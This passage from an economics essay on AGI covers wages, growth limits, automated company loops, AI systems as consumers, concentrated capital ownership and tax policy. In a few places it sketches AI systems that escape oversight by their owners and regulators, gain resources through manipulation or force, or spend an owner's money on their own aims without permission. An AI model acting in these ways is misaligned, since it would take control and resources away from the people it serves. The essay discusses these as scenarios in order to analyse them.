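| More than 18% | None, after a collapse |

Up to a point, then, faster automation is better for workers, and beyond that point it quickly becomes worse.

They also simulate four scenarios. With 1% of the remaining tasks automated each year, output grows at about 2% a year and wages rise with it, much as they did over the past century. If machines can do all tasks within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes only five years, wages collapse after about three. In both cases output eventually grows at 18% a year. In the fourth scenario, AI quickly automates many tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains. Wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough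 capital has accumulated.

The 18% growth rate follows almost directly from the assumption that capital in a fully automated economy produces output worth half its own value each year. If it produced 30% of its value, growth would be 8%. The economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected growth of only about 4% with very capable AI, but they were forecasting for real countries, where constraints such as planning permission for factories can slow growth.

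Korinek and Suh find that scarce natural resources make the outlook for workers much worse. In their mildest scenario, adding minerals that account for a tenth of all income causes wages to peak after about ten years. After 25 years, an extra worker is worth no more than an extra unit of capital, even though machines never take over every task.

### A market with no resting point

In *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes says he thinks economists hold two beliefs that can't both be true of AGI. The first is that a larger population doesn't permanently lower wages, because people keep finding new productive things to do. The second is that manufactured goods get cheaper as factories make more of them. He accepts that both have plenty of historical support.

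AGI would be both a worker and a manufactured good. The chips, electricity and robots it runs on should stay expensive if it behaves like a growing population, because there will always be valuable work for them, but they should become cheap if it behaves like a product. Byrnes guesses that running an AGI would cost well under $0.10 an hour, so people competing with it for work could not earn enough to eat.

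He concludes that the price of AGI would not stabilize. Manufacturers would make a fortune by building more AGI when the price was high, and AGI entrepreneurs would make a fortune by finding new uses for it when the price was low, which would raise demand again. Supply and demand would both keep growing, and he expects the economy to grow by much more than 100% a year. This contradicts a third belief with strong historical support, that economies don't grow that fast.

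Byrnes claims that the market for AGI would have no normal price to return to, although on any given day there would still be a price at which supply matched demand. If demand for socks quadruples, their price rises until new factories open, then returns to about where it was. But more AGI would create more demand for AGI.

Even so, the claim is too strong, because the price can stay constant if supply and demand grow at the same rate. In Restrepo's model, for example, the price of compute settles at *A* while the quantity grows forever. One commenter on the essay also asks what the price is relative to. A chip could become cheaper compared with the whole economy while its earnings still buy as much rice or housing as before. Byrnes's argument does support the conclusion that the quantity of AGI would keep growing until something ran out.

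Energy is a good candidate for a limit on growth. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use doubled every year, it would exceed that in just over 13 years. Making the economy ten times as energy-efficient would delay this by a little over three years. Land would run short sooner. Byrnes himself imagines the race continuing until solar cells and factories cover the Earth's surface. Materials look less restrictive in the long run, because even a human brain is made of common elements, but redesigning chips and motors to avoid a scarce metal takes time.

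These limits allow a decade of extraordinary growth but not a century of it, at least on Earth. They also allow the market to reach an equilibrium it would otherwise lack. In the version of Korinek and Suh's model with scarce minerals, each new machine adds less than the last, until investors no longer find it worthwhile to build more. The price of machine labour then stops changing, and human workers earn no more than that price.

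### Earlier jumps in growth

Robin Hanson offers some historical evidence that growth far above today's rates is possible. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), he divides the human past into three periods of fairly steady growth. While people lived by hunting and gathering, their numbers doubled about every 250,000 years. After people adopted farming, the doubling time fell to about 900 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, world output has doubled about every 15 years. Each transition took less time than one doubling had taken in the period before it.

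Growth became about 250 times faster with farming and 60 times faster with industry. Hanson suggests that another jump of this size would make the world economy double every week to month, though his own figures imply a doubling time of three weeks to three months. If energy use also doubled every month, it would take just over a year to exceed the energy of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

Two jumps are very little to extrapolate from. The early figures are also rough, and for hunter-gatherers they measure population instead of output. Growth has also slowed since Hanson wrote, to around 3% a year, which doubles world output in about 23 years. But the history shows that a growth rate can last for thousands of years and then jump, so it's a mistake to dismiss rapid growth merely because nobody alive has seen it.

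Hanson's explanation for a third jump is more persuasive than the extrapolation. An invention that improves only farming or manufacturing can't change overall growth very much, but machines that replace human labour could, because about two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Factories can make these machines much faster than people can raise and educate children, and computing gets cheaper every year. Hanson had computer copies of human brains in mind, but the argument applies to any AGI. He expected wages to rise or fall quickly depending on which tasks were left for people, and to become too low to live on if machines could do every task.

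### Early evidence on jobs and productivity

Nothing like this has happened yet, although there are signs that AI is affecting some workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) analysed American payroll records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Pay changed much less than employment. Their August 2026 update put the employment gap at 19% but found no widespread displacement.

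In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched the answers to official records. AI chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time on average but had no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and the researchers could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The study covers only about the first two years of chatbots, before agents were in common use.

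Measurements of AI's effect on productivity also vary widely. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support staff and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15% more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. Both studies used tools that are now obsolete, and neither can show what happens when AI does the whole job.

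None of this helps much in choosing between the models, because they make similar predictions while AI can do only some tasks. In all of them, average wages could hold steady while workers in the most exposed jobs lose out. In Korinek and Suh's example, wages are still rising when machines do 75% of tasks, and soon afterwards they fall by 85%. A falling labour share would not show which model is right either, because the US labour share was falling long before chatbots.

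Better evidence would come from an occupation that AI had taken over almost completely. If Restrepo is right, the pay of workers who stayed in it would fall to about the cost of the compute that could replace them and then level off. If Barnett is right, their pay would keep falling as more AI systems came into use, while landowners and power companies took a growing share of income. If physical work is the lasting bottleneck, plumbers' wages should rise about as fast as the economy grows.

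## Whom an AI-run economy would produce for

Forecasts in which output soars while wages fall to almost nothing seem to leave out the customers. Barnett's claim that wages could drop below subsistence quickly drew this objection. The argument is that if companies automate every job, people will have no pay to spend on what the companies make, so falling sales would stop companies from automating long before wages got that low.

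### The missing customers

The objection is partly right. Every sale needs a buyer, so a forecast that combines mass destitution with booming sales of groceries and family cars contradicts itself.

Selling goods creates income for somebody, even if machines do the work. Suppose an economy sells $100 worth of goods, of which workers receive $60 and the owners of companies, land and machines receive $40. If machines take over the work and wages fall to $1, the owners receive $99. They won't want millions of family cars, but they may want yachts, telescopes or more factories. Carmakers would then shrink and shipyards would grow. The government could also tax the owners and spend the money itself, and companies could buy power stations and chips from one another. In "The Midas Plague", robots keep making dinners nobody wants, but a company with unsold dinners would switch to making something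 else.

Demand can fall short if the people who receive the income don't spend it. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), a "stress test" of rapid AI adoption, assumes that owners spend less of each extra dollar than workers do. If workers spend 90 cents and owners 40, moving $30 from wages to profits cuts consumption by $15. Unless investment or government spending fills the gap, sales and output fall, which could cause a bad recession during a fast transition. But the need for demand doesn't keep wages from falling, because owners and governments can fill the gap without hiring anyone.

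Weak sales might not stop companies from automating. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a company that keeps all the savings from automating but bears only part of the resulting loss in demand. Suppose one of ten identical companies replaces a worker paid $50,000 with AI that costs $20,000, saving $30,000. The worker then spends $40,000 less, spread evenly across the ten companies, so the one that automated loses only $4,000 in sales. If all ten do the same, each saves $30,000 and loses $40,000 in sales, yet none would gain by rehiring on its own. Companies could therefore automate past the point where it benefits them as a group, provided that other spending doesn't replace the lost wages.

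### The Ascended Economy

In all these cases, the spending ultimately serves people, even if only a few rich ones. In his 2016 Slate Star Codex essay *Ascended Economy?*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander imagines an economy where spending no longer serves people.

Alexander starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with business software. Each change raises profits. Next, an automated investment fund buys the shares, and the customers become trucking companies that carry raw materials to other factories. If the same thing happens everywhere,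 automated banks lend to automated companies that supply other automated companies. The economy opens mines, builds railways and perhaps reaches other planets, but it no longer produces anything for people.

In his smallest version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses the robots to produce steel. If a robot takes five tonnes of steel to build and mines enough ore for ten tonnes before it wears out, the two companies can double their robots every generation by trading only with each other.

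Alexander also gives a good reason to doubt this would happen. The first companies existed to sell things to people, and later ones to supply those companies, so nobody would pay to set up a loop that served no one. It would have to form by accident, perhaps through a long chain of suppliers, each slightly out of line with what its customer wants. If each of 100 links preserved 99% of the original purpose, 37% would survive, but less than 1% would if each preserved 95%. His example of an accidental loop is a book about fly genetics whose price rose above $20 million because two sellers' pricing programs kept responding to each other, but nobody bought it at that price. A loop of real companies would have to keep paying for steel and electricity, and somebody would be losing money they could have spent on themselves.

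Owners who want dividends are therefore the most obvious obstacle. Alexander calls people the "stockholders of last resort", because however many funds own other funds, the chain should end with a human investor. The law helps to keep it that way. British law, for example, generally bars a subsidiary from holding shares in its parent, which makes it harder for companies to own one another in a circle. But property doesn't always need a human owner. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which has no shareholders, controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. People run the foundation and receive its grants, but a foundation whose trustees were software and whose only purpose was growth would closely resemble Alexander's automated fund.

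Such a fund might gain ground by never paying anyone. Suppose two groups of companies start out equal and earn 20% a year on their capital. One reinvests everything, while the other pays a quarter of its earnings to people and grows at 15%. After 50 years, the companies that pay dividends have only 11% of the total capital, but both their capital and their dividends have grown more than 1,000-fold. The faster-growing group harms them only if it outbids them for something scarce or uses force. Full reinvestment isn't a bad sign in itself, since a patient owner may want it for decades and then sell the shares, but people lose out when nobody can order it to stop.

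*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes how competition might take away that power. In its scenario, companies adopt management software because companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other, too fast for their boards or regulators to follow. They also sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. Countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Eventually the companies use up the farmland and drinking water that people depend on.

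Software that faithfully served its owners probably wouldn't let them starve. Owners might lose oversight if their boards told the software to stop consulting them because they were losing deals to faster rivals during every meeting. A board that reversed the order alone would lose business again. But the owners could still receive dividends, since a standing order to pay shareholders 5% of profits requires no meetings and hardly any time. The payments would stop only if the software had aims of its own or the owners lost the power to enforce their rights.

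Alexander also worries about enforcement. He imagines a ride-hailing program that takes payment in Bitcoin and buys its own computing time. A government could close it only by arresting every driver and passenger, whereas a steel mill would be much easier to find and shut down. He doesn't expect the Ascended Economy to happen, though, because he thinks a superintelligence would probably transform the world before companies had time to build such an economy.

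### By the machines and for the machines

An economy could work without human consumers, whether or not companies would drift into one. In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) treats people and machines alike, as entities that supply work and use resources to maintain themselves and multiply. In the conference slides, Korinek calls it a fallacy that an economy needs humans to provide demand.

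A version of Korinek's equation with made-up numbers shows why. The amount of land is fixed, and output is ten times the square root of the number of workers, human or machine. A person needs one unit of output a year to live, while a machine that does the same work needs 0.1 units a year for power and replacement.

| People | Machines | Output | Used by machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
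| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 100 | 2,400 | 500 | 240 | 260 |
| 0 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The machines in the last row have full employment and a use for everything they make. Their economy also produces twice as much as the one that is best for 100 people.

The outcome depends on who owns the land and the machines. If people own both, they stop building machines at 2,400, because one more would use more than it added to output. If the machines own the land, its rent can cover part of their upkeep, and their number can grow to 10,000. At that point, an extra worker would add only 0.05 units a year, a twentieth of what a person needs.

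The model assumes that machines multiply whenever they have the resources, as Malthus assumed people would. Real machines would do so only if their owners or their own aims led them to. Under that assumption, Korinek finds that as machines become ever more productive, people disappear from the economy in the long run unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that machines need something only human workers can provide, which the definition of AGI rules out. The second is that the fixed resources people live on are useless to machines, which is unlikely for land and energy. The third is that people keep ownership of everything, including the machines. Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AI systems own property might keep the peace for a while, but it would remove this last protection in Korinek's model.

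Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, writes that machines could gain control of resources by earning more than people, saving more patiently, or using manipulation or force. None of this requires consciousness, and Korinek concludes that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible.

### Whether AI systems can be consumers

Final consumption means buying things for their own sake, which leaves out most of what AI systems would buy. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) imagines AI agents that earn cryptocurrency for their work and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. He is right that a power company needn't care whether its customer is a person or a program. But the agents would buy these things to do their jobs, just as Ruth buys diesel for her vans only because people want parcels delivered.

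Spending on an AI system's own projects is harder to classify. The international rules for national accounts allow only households, governments and certain non-profit bodies to have final consumption. That made sense while only people had both money and wants. If an AI system spent its own capital on its own goals, its spending would affect producers the same way a person's does, so there is a good case for calling it consumption.

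An economy can run on demand for goods that people don't usually enjoy. If everyone gave up films and restaurants and spent the money on rockets and cancer research, the economy would make more rockets and laboratory equipment. Once workers and factories had switched over, it wouldn't collapse for lack of demand. An AI system that wanted quantum computers, or even an endless supply of paperclips, could keep factories just as busy.

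A common objection is that the purpose of the spending matters. Someone who spends her own savings on a rocket, without seeking a profit, is consuming. If every listed company announced that it was also buying rockets without seeking a profit, share prices would crash and lenders would want their money back, even though the rockets were identical, because the companies would be spending money that other people expected to get back.

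The objection is correct, but AI systems may still be consumers, depending on whose money they spend and why. Suppose Ruth's system buys computing time to work on number theory. If she asked for it out of curiosity, the consumption is hers. If the system expects the work to improve its delivery routes, the purchase is an investment. If it wants the answer for its own sake and uses her money without permission, Ruth suffers a loss, much as if an employee had stolen from her. To be a consumer in the full sense, the system would have to spend its own money.

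Whom we count as a consumer also depends partly on law. Where slavery was legal, an owner could treat the food he gave enslaved people as a cost of production, like fodder for horses. After abolition, the same food counted as consumption. AI systems might or might not deserve a similar change of status, but the example shows that economic accounts reflect a prior decision about whose wants count, so we can't use them to make that decision.

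*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) works out what people might receive if such a system owned all the capital. Suppose capital worth 100 grows to 120 in a year, and the system spends 4.8 (4%) on its own projects. The government takes 4% of the rest, about 4.6, and gives it to people. The remaining 110.6 is next year's capital, so people's consumption grows by nearly 11% a year, although they own nothing and do no work. A 20% tax would give them 23 in the first year, but the capital would then shrink by about 8% a year. In the simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which the paper puts at around 4%. This assumes that a government could still collect taxes from a system that owned everything.

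### How GDP could mislead

Gross domestic product (GDP) would be a poor guide to how people were doing in such an economy. It measures the value of what a country produces, excluding goods used up in making other goods. In Alexander's loop, statisticians would leave out the steel but count the mining robots as investment. GDP could therefore keep doubling while people got nothing.

Subtracting the cost of replacing worn-out machines would help. In the economy of 10,000 machines, all 1,000 units of output go to keeping the machines running, so nothing is left after these costs if statisticians treat the machines as equipment. But if they treat the machines as consumers, they would count the 1,000 units as consumption, just as they don't subtract people's food from national income.

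*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output growth that doesn't reach the income people spend. The term is a useful warning that GDP and company profits can rise while many households get poorer. But the paper identifies the gap by comparing output with income from work, which would exaggerate the problem if people lived mainly on dividends or government payments.

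GDP can also miss real improvements. If a free AI doctor replaces a $100 appointment and cures the patient just as well, recorded spending falls by $100. Even when statisticians capture an improvement, its effect on GDP depends on how much people spend in that industry. An industry that accounts for 2% of spending and doubles its output in a year adds only about two percentage points to growth, however much it changes daily life. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says AI will make free digital services and changes in quality harder to measure. It also says better measurement wouldn't be enough, because the same technology could produce either concentrated ownership or shorter working hours and better health. Figures for what ordinary people consume and how much food, housing and care they can afford would be more informative than total output.

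### A small share of a very large economy

People could become much richer even if nearly all output went elsewhere. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which people consume 60 and the rest is invested. Output then doubles ten times, to 102,400, while the population stays the same. If people's share falls from 60% to 1%, they consume 1,024, about 17 times as much as before. They would consume less than at the start only if their share fell below about 0.06%. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future close to that threshold, in which a fairly stagnant human economy continues beside a booming AI economy and the human share of the total gradually vanishes.

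This is reassuring for clothes, medicines and other goods that factories can make more of, but much less so for land. When the supply of something is fixed, how much of it people can get depends on their share of the spending, so spending much more doesn't help them if everyone else's spending has grown far more.

Suppose every buyer, human or AI, spends a tenth of its budget on renting land. People's share of the land then falls from 60% to 1%, because rents rise 1,024-fold while their budget rises only 17-fold. One per cent of the world's land outside Antarctica is about 160 square metres for each person now alive, but feeding one person on American maize takes about 200. Although people's consumption would be 17 times what it was, they could not grow enough to eat, even if all the land were as good as an Iowa cornfield.

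They would spend more on land before they went hungry. If they spent half their budget on it, they would get nearly 5% of the land, or almost 800 square metres each, and would still have about nine times as much to spend on everything else as they had at the start. But if their share of output fell to 0.1%, even their whole budget would rent only about 160 square metres each. They could then starve even though their income, measured in manufactured goods, would be 70% higher than before the boom.

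These numbers are pessimistic because they are based on the assumption that AI systems would want the same land as people. Data centres and solar panels can go in deserts or at sea instead of on farmland. People could also get more food from less land with heated greenhouses or by growing edible microbes in tanks, but both methods take a lot of energy, which AI systems would also want.

The supply of energy can grow much more than the supply of land, but using energy on Earth does damage that its price may not reflect. Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. If humanity's current energy use of 20 terawatts doubled six times, and the extra came from nuclear power, the waste heat alone would eventually warm the planet by about 2°C. Machines could tolerate warming that would ruin harvests, so their owners might have little reason to stop increasing their energy use unless a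 government made them pay for the damage.

Higher rents hurt only the people who have to pay them. In the example, the land earns 10,240 a year, ten times what people consume when their share is 1%. If people still owned the land, they could live on the rent and consume far more. Their share could fall to 1% only if they had already sold or lost most of the land, or if somebody else was collecting the rent.

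## What people could live on

Rent helps only people who own land, and most people own little or none. Most working-age adults live mainly on wages. If machines could do every job, people could still get money by selling work that somebody wants done by a human, by owning a share of what the machines earn, or by receiving payments from a government or a donor. The sums could be large, but it is harder to say whether people could make anyone pay them.

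### Work that buyers want from a person

The economist Daniel Susskind gives three reasons why paid work might survive even if machines do everything better than people. Comparative advantage may leave people with jobs, though it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Customers may prefer a human being, and people may think it wrong to leave certain decisions to a machine.

Susskind separates preferences about the outcome of a job from preferences about the process. Someone who hires an accountant wants a correct tax return and probably won't miss the meeting if software produces one. But chess fans want to watch people play, and the game is more popular now than when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Susskind finds similar preferences in art, where people admire the fact that a person carved the statue, and in care, where a dying patient may want company from someone who can feel distress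 as well as recognise it. But he warns that professionals often mistake a customer's habit for a preference. For example, many shoppers who liked the cashier still use the automated checkout.

What buyers pay is better evidence of what they value than what they say. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas reports an experiment with Graelin Mandel in which people bid for art prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many. For an AI-made print, the increase was only 21%. The experiment measures how much exclusivity adds to a print's value, not how much more people pay for human work in general. In a 2023 series of experiments by Horton, White and Iyengar, people also rated pictures lower when they were labelled as AI-made.

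Evidence from real markets is less encouraging for human workers. In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that a ride in one of Waymo's driverless taxis in San Francisco cost about $20 on average, compared with roughly $15 for an Uber or Lyft with a driver. The car and the novelty explain some of the difference, but many passengers evidently didn't mind having no driver, and some paid extra to ride without one. Goldberg and Lam found that after an online image marketplace began accepting AI-made pictures, customers bought more images and many human artists left.

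### The relational sector

Imas nevertheless expects a large part of the economy to keep employing people because they are people. He calls this the relational sector and includes nursing, teaching, therapy, hospitality, childcare and crafts in it. His opening example is Starbucks, which spent years automating its cafés, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas.

Imas bases this argument on what happened to farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites a 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, which attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. Imas therefore looks at what people buy as they get richer. The richest fifth of American households spend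 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. If AI makes everybody richer, Imas expects spending to shift the same way, towards work that already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

He doesn't claim that labour will keep its current share of income, but a smaller share of a much larger economy could still mean higher pay.

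The economist Philip Trammell objected, in a reply under Imas's essay, that comparing rich and poor people today poorly predicts what everyone will buy later. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people then, yet we spend almost nothing on performers, because people kept inventing other things to buy. AI would presumably speed up that invention.

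This is a good reply to anyone who predicts the future from how billionaires spend their money. Performers are a narrow category, though, and spending on nurses and teachers has grown enormously. But people have so far hired nurses because no machine could do the job. Until one can, we can't tell from past spending on care whether people prefer human beings or just had no alternative.

Even if the preference lasts, the work it supports might not pay well. The blogger Gijs, who doubts that AI will change the economy this much, points out that people who lost their jobs could all open bakeries, but customers want only so much artisanal bread. Suppose a town's ten bakers each sell 100 loaves a day at $10. After spending $5 a loaf on flour, fuel and rent, each earns $500 a day. Thirty newcomers then open shops, the price falls to $7, and the town buys 1,400 loaves a day. Each baker now sells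 35 and earns $70. Customers with spare time would also bake at home, as Gijs began to do when a good loaf in Singapore cost about 15 Singapore dollars and the ingredients cost three.

Exclusivity makes this worse. If a handmade suit is valuable partly because other people can't have one, a million more tailors would reduce that value. And if one person in a hundred owned nearly everything, each owner would have to employ 99 others full-time to keep everyone in work. A few owners might want 99 servants, but nobody has time for that many lessons, massages and recitals. The relational sector could support a great many people if incomes were already widely spread, but it probably wouldn't spread them on its own.

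### Work that the law reserves for people

Susskind's moral reason applies where people think a human ought to decide, as in sentencing a prisoner or firing a weapon. He thinks it holds firmly only for people who would insist on a human judge however much better the machine's verdicts were. Anyone who also cares about results will accept a machine once its decisions are good enough.

Legislatures can reserve work for people by law. In August 2025 Illinois barred AI systems from providing therapy, with fines of up to $10,000, while letting licensed therapists use them for paperwork. New Jersey has forbidden drivers to pump their own petrol since 1949, which keeps attendants employed in work that drivers could do themselves. Unions can win similar protection by contract. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts ratified an agreement in February 2025 that raises pay by about 62% over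 six years and bars fully automated terminals.

Such rules work better for jobs that have to happen in a particular place. Illinois can inspect a clinic, but a resident with a phone can talk to a chatbot run from anywhere. Customers also bear the cost, so each protected group lives partly off the others. If every trade had a rule like New Jersey's ban on self-service gas, people would keep their jobs but give up much of what machines could have made for them.

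The source of the income also changes. If an AI writes a prescription and the doctor only signs it, the patient is paying for the doctor's legal right to sign. That right is closer to property than to work, and a single law can abolish it.

A more hopeful view gives everybody a role of this kind. As AI takes over the work, people would first become managers of AI staff, then chief executives of small automated companies, and finally something like a board of directors for the whole economy. They would choose the goals, explain them and check whether the AI systems were meeting them. One attraction is that people would have a reason to keep this role, since goals chosen by AI might no longer be their own. But a board needs to understand the company well enough to overrule its managers, and human boards often fail at that even when the managers are human.

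The comparison also assumes that people already own shares, so it doesn't explain where their income would come from. Directors answer to shareholders, and someone with no shares gets no vote and no dividend. Political citizenship might give people a vote, but they would still need to own something to receive a dividend.

### Who owns the machines

Trammell has also written about ownership, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as wars, inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future.

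In their view, he was wrong about the past because capital needed workers, so extra machines earned less when there was no one to run them. Suppose a country has machines worth 100 that earn 10% a year, so the owners receive 10. If the owners save enough to double the machines but there are no more workers to run them, the return might fall to 4%. The owners then receive only 8, and wages rise because each worker has more equipment, so the owners' saving lowers their share of income. If the new machines are robots that run themselves, the return might fall only to 8%, and the owners receive 16. Nothing then stops the owners' share of all income from climbing towards 100% as they keep saving.

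The argument assumes that machines can make every good or a close enough substitute, that capital is plentiful, and that property survives the change. It doesn't assume that human work becomes worthless. Trammell writes in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that the most straightforward models predict rising wages, though he thinks wages could also fall to zero. Even if wages rise, they might be tiny compared with the income from capital.

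Inequality in such a world would depend at first on who owns capital now. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. Of the publicly traded shares that American households own, the richest 1% hold 54% and the poorest half hold 1%. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. For those a little better off, the main asset is often a house, which does not help build robots or data centres. The highest national Gini coefficient for income on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel suggest something like 0.95 for a fully automated economy, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return.

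People would save at different rates, so gaps in wealth could widen. Suppose capital earns 20% a year. A household with $10 million spends a tenth of its income, while one with $100,000 has to spend four-fifths. The first household's wealth grows at 18% a year and the second's at 4%. After 30 years, the second household has about $324,000, more than three times what it started with. The first has about $1.4 billion, which is more than 4,000 times as much as the second, up from 100 times at the start.

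Returns would probably differ between investors as well. The share of American corporate capital in private companies has risen from 8% to 19% since 2000, and small savers can rarely invest in those companies. The sultan of Oman can own part of an AI start-up directly, while an American with an ordinary retirement account can't. Today a founder with a good idea can still become richer than people who inherited their wealth. If the entrepreneurs are machines that somebody owns, people will no longer be able to get rich that way, and Trammell and Patel expect nearly all wealth to end up with whoever was richest at the transition, saved most, and took well-judged risks.

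### Taxing capital, and the objections

They propose Piketty's remedy, a worldwide tax on capital at rates that rise with wealth. They would especially tax large inheritances and would subsidise small ones, since people care less about their heirs' money than their own, so taxing bequests does less to discourage saving. They also suggest letting small savers pool their money to get into the investments that rich people use, making it easier for companies to sell shares to the public, and requiring the rich to spend a minimum amount each year.

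The tax would have to be worldwide because factories that need no workers can go anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she sends all new investment to the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one after about eight years. If it earns 100%, that takes about seven months. A country that refused to join the agreement could soon outgrow the signatories, which would then struggle to punish it. Land can't move, but natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, so a tax on them could raise no more than that.

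Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, argues that the essay treats an extreme case as the natural one. For labour's share of income to fall to zero, either machines must replace people perfectly in every task, or capital must keep growing forever. Capital keeps growing only if each additional machine earns enough to cover its depreciation and give savers a return. AI chips may lose 30% of their value a year because better ones replace them. If savers want another 3%, each new machine has to earn 33% a year, however many machines already exist. Albrecht thinks capital's share is more likely to rise to perhaps 70% or 80% and stop there.

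The correction to "zero" is fair, but it doesn't reduce the predicted inequality much, since a country where capital takes 80% of income would already be far more unequal than any rich country today. The point about obsolescence is also weaker than it looks. Last year's chip loses value because this year's does more for the same money, which makes this year's chip a better investment.

His objection to the tax is stronger. Suppose savers insist on 5% after tax. If the government takes half of the return, they will build machines only where capital earns 10% before tax, so the economy ends up with fewer machines. As long as people still work alongside those machines, they produce and earn less, so a tax meant for the owners falls on workers. A world agreement stops investors from moving their money but can't make them save it. Once almost nobody lives on wages, the objection is much weaker,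 though the tax still slows growth, which Trammell and Patel accept. Until then, perhaps for decades, a heavy capital tax could hurt the people it was supposed to help.

### What a government could tax

Most rich countries get much of their revenue from taxing wages. A 30% tax on wages raises 18% of output if wages make up 60% of output, but only 1.5% if they make up 5%. Korinek and Lockwood therefore expect governments to move from taxing work to taxing consumption, and later, if AI systems use most resources for their own purposes, to taxing the systems' capital directly.

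A consumption tax reaches rich people who have never worked, because they have to spend their money to enjoy it. It also doesn't reduce the return on saving. With a tax of 25% on top of every price, $1,000 buys $800 worth of goods. If the owner invests it for a year at 10%, she has $1,100, which buys $880 worth, so waiting still gets her 10% more. A 50% tax on her interest would cut that to 5%. A consumption tax takes a larger share of a poor household's income than of a rich one's, but the government can more than make up for this by paying everyone the same amount. A family that spends $20,000, including $4,000 of tax, and receives $10,000 from the government gains $6,000 overall.

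A consumption tax does nothing about fortunes whose owners don't spend them. An heir who lives modestly and controls half the country's robots pays very little. If the concern includes power as well as how much people can buy, a tax on spending isn't enough. Trammell and Patel make the same complaint.

Korinek and Lockwood apply the same reasoning to taxes on AI itself. A token tax would apply to the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which many AI companies already use as their billing unit. While people are still the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would charge the tax only on final use, such as a family's chatbot subscription. Ruth's dispatch system is a business input, so taxing it would raise the price of every delivery and discourage her from investing. A tax on robots or compute would do so more directly. They would leave taxes on robots and compute for the later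 stage, when most output might otherwise bypass people completely.

They would tax rents heavily at every stage. A rent here is any return beyond what was needed to get the investment made, such as the extra profit from a monopoly. If a company would have built a data centre for a 10% return and earns 40%, the government can take most of the extra 30 points without losing the data centre. But a high return may also be the reward for taking a risk, and tax inspectors can't easily tell that reward from a rent.

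In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) compares the change to the creation of the welfare state and the spread of income and value-added taxes, and notes that governments sometimes made such changes late.

### Proposals and measures of 2025 and 2026

Governments have so far done little that they describe as preparation for AGI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested that AI companies might pay the government about 3% of their revenue from models, which it would redistribute. On $100 billion of revenue, that would be $3 billion, or less than $9 for each American. In October 2025 a report by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff proposed a robot tax on large companies and a 32-hour week without loss of pay. By Korinek and Lockwood's reasoning, a robot tax now would mostly discourage investment.

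Other ideas would give people capital instead of income. Trammell and Patel mention a 2025 proposal by Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few very large companies that would sell shares to the public and be regulated like utilities. People with no savings would still need money to buy the shares.

The United States adopted a small measure of this kind in July 2025, with a law that gives every American child born from 2025 to 2028 $1,000 invested in a fund of American shares. At 7% a year, the money grows to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday. If an automated economy returned 20% a year, the money would grow to about $26,600. But everybody else's shares would have grown just as fast, so the child would be richer but would still have the same wealth relative to someone who started with $1 billion in shares.

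The Marshall Islands went further in November 2025, when it began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter from a trust fund that the United States had largely financed. This is a national basic income funded by capital rather than taxes on wages, though it has nothing to do with AI.

### A basic income from AI profits

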